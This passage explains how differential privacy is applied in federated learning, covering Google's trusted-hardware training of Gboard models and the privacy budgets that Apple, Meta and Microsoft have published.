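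The guarantee also assumes the server is *honest but curious*, meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A malicious server could tamper with the key exchange or add fake phones that contribute no noise. If 9,900 phones in a cohort of 10,000 were fake, the noise would have a tenth of its intended standard deviation, and ρ for each real phone would be a hundred times as large.

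In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026) have each client add local noise to its update and then split the result into random-looking shares for several servers, so that no single server can read the update. They report better accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting an update into shares doesn't change the noise in the sum, so any gain must come from less noise per client or from some other change in the training.

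Distributed noise is also hard to combine with DP-FTRL, which subtracts part of the noise from earlier rounds. A server can store that noise, but phones that join round 200 don't have the noise that other phones added in round 199, so they have to add independent noise in every round. This makes the model less accurate.

Two papers aim to match the accuracy of server-added noise while protecting users from the server. In *DMM* (2024), clients pass secret shares on to later cohorts, so that noise can be correlated across rounds without any one party knowing it. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024) proposes adding each round's total to a protected store, from which the server can read only certain combinations of totals. When *Secure Stateful Aggregation* appeared, the industrial deployments of DP-FTRL still relied on a trusted server.

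### Training inside trusted hardware

Google's newest system, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, trains Gboard models on encrypted uploads inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

A training run has five steps:

1. The phone prepares its training data and fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
2. The phone checks a public log for two entries: the key service's software and an *access policy*. The policy contains the training program and the digital fingerprints of the software that will run it.
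3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE whose software matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the results that the policy allows.

Anyone can read the policy in the public log and check that the program clips each user's contribution and adds enough noise. Google can keep some processing steps secret if the program applies them to each user's data separately, because clipping then limits their effect. The key service aims to delete the keys after a set period, such as 30 days, so that nobody can decrypt the uploads later.

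If the program crashed and then repeated a round whose result it had already released, the operator would get two noisy versions of the same total and could average out some of the noise. The key service prevents this by limiting which saved states the program can restart from. For example, if the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart only from the states it saved after rounds 200 to 205, so it can't release round 200 again.

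In this design, the phone's training data leaves the phone, although keeping it there was once the defining feature of federated learning. Daly and colleagues defend the change with a newer definition of federated learning, under which clients must control which programs may use their data and how those programs anonymise it. Whether a user is better off depends on whether they trust the hardware that protects the encrypted data more than they trust Google's handling of individual updates.

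The program can also space out each phone's participations evenly, which reduces the noise needed for the same guarantee. The table compares English models from the two systems.

| | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| MaxP at 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| MinSep at 5,000 rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| ρ in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the live test, each version of the model ran on 3.5 million phones. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The threefold reduction in ρ corresponds to a proportionally smaller drop in epsilon, from 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ by the simple formula. The baseline was the English model then in production rather than Google's best earlier result. Xu and colleagues had already reached ρ = 0.25 for US English in 2023, in a shorter run. The new model was the first in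 Gboard to give outsiders a way to check the guarantee.

The new system also reaches more people. For the Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The earlier system took 38 days to get contributions from 8.5 million phones. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. Because an upload takes much less time than local training, phones that are rarely available have more influence on the model than before.

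Daly and colleagues list several limits. Current trusted execution environments (TEEs) have known weaknesses, including *side channels*, indirect signals such as timing that can reveal what a program is processing. Differential privacy limits what the released model reveals, but it doesn't protect data that leaks from the hardware during training. So far, the system has trained only models with up to 10 million weights, and larger ones may need graphics processors inside the TEE. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so amplification by sampling doesn't strengthen the privacy guarantee.

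Users still have to trust the hardware makers, here AMD and Intel, and the software on their own phones. They also depend on outside experts to read the published programs, since few users could find a mistake in the noise calculation themselves.

### Apple, Meta and Microsoft

Other companies have published much less about their models. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model that decides which app should handle a request to the virtual assistant. In a simulation with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the model reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training. Apple then trained a model on real devices and tested it on about 15 million of them for two weeks. Prompts to clarify a request were 15.6% less frequent than with the old model.

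The paper gives no epsilon for the training on real devices, and the epsilon from its simulation doesn't apply there. The simulation assumed one record per user on average, so it barely tested the difference between protecting a record and protecting a user. It also added noise centrally, whereas the real devices add noise before encrypting and sending their updates.

Apple publishes epsilons for some statistics it collects with local noise. Ted's list gives 4 for popular emojis and 16 for new words, per user per day. Under basic composition, someone who contributes new words every day for a month could reach a total epsilon of 480. For a feature that learns which kinds of scenes people photograph, Apple states an epsilon of 1 but not the unit of privacy, so the number can't be interpreted.

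Meta described its production system for federated learning in *Papaya* (2021), which left differential privacy to future work. According to *Confidential Federated Computations*, that system used trusted execution environments but gave outsiders no way to verify it. *Applied Federated Learning* (2022) describes an architecture that adds differential privacy and combines updates in a trusted environment, for research and "potential production deployment". *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) centres its guarantees on the user's device, but it covers statistics from one or a few rounds, not model training. Meta does not appear to have published a user-level epsilon for any model it trained with federated learning.

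Microsoft reports an epsilon of 4, with a delta below 10⁻⁷, for a model that suggests replies in its Office tools. Ted's list doesn't describe the model as federated, and it notes that Microsoft didn't specify the privacy unit. A separate Microsoft post suggests that an epsilon of 4 is company policy for private machine learning and covers each user's data over six months. If so, someone who uses the tools for two years could contribute data in four such periods, for a total epsilon of up to 16 by basic composition.
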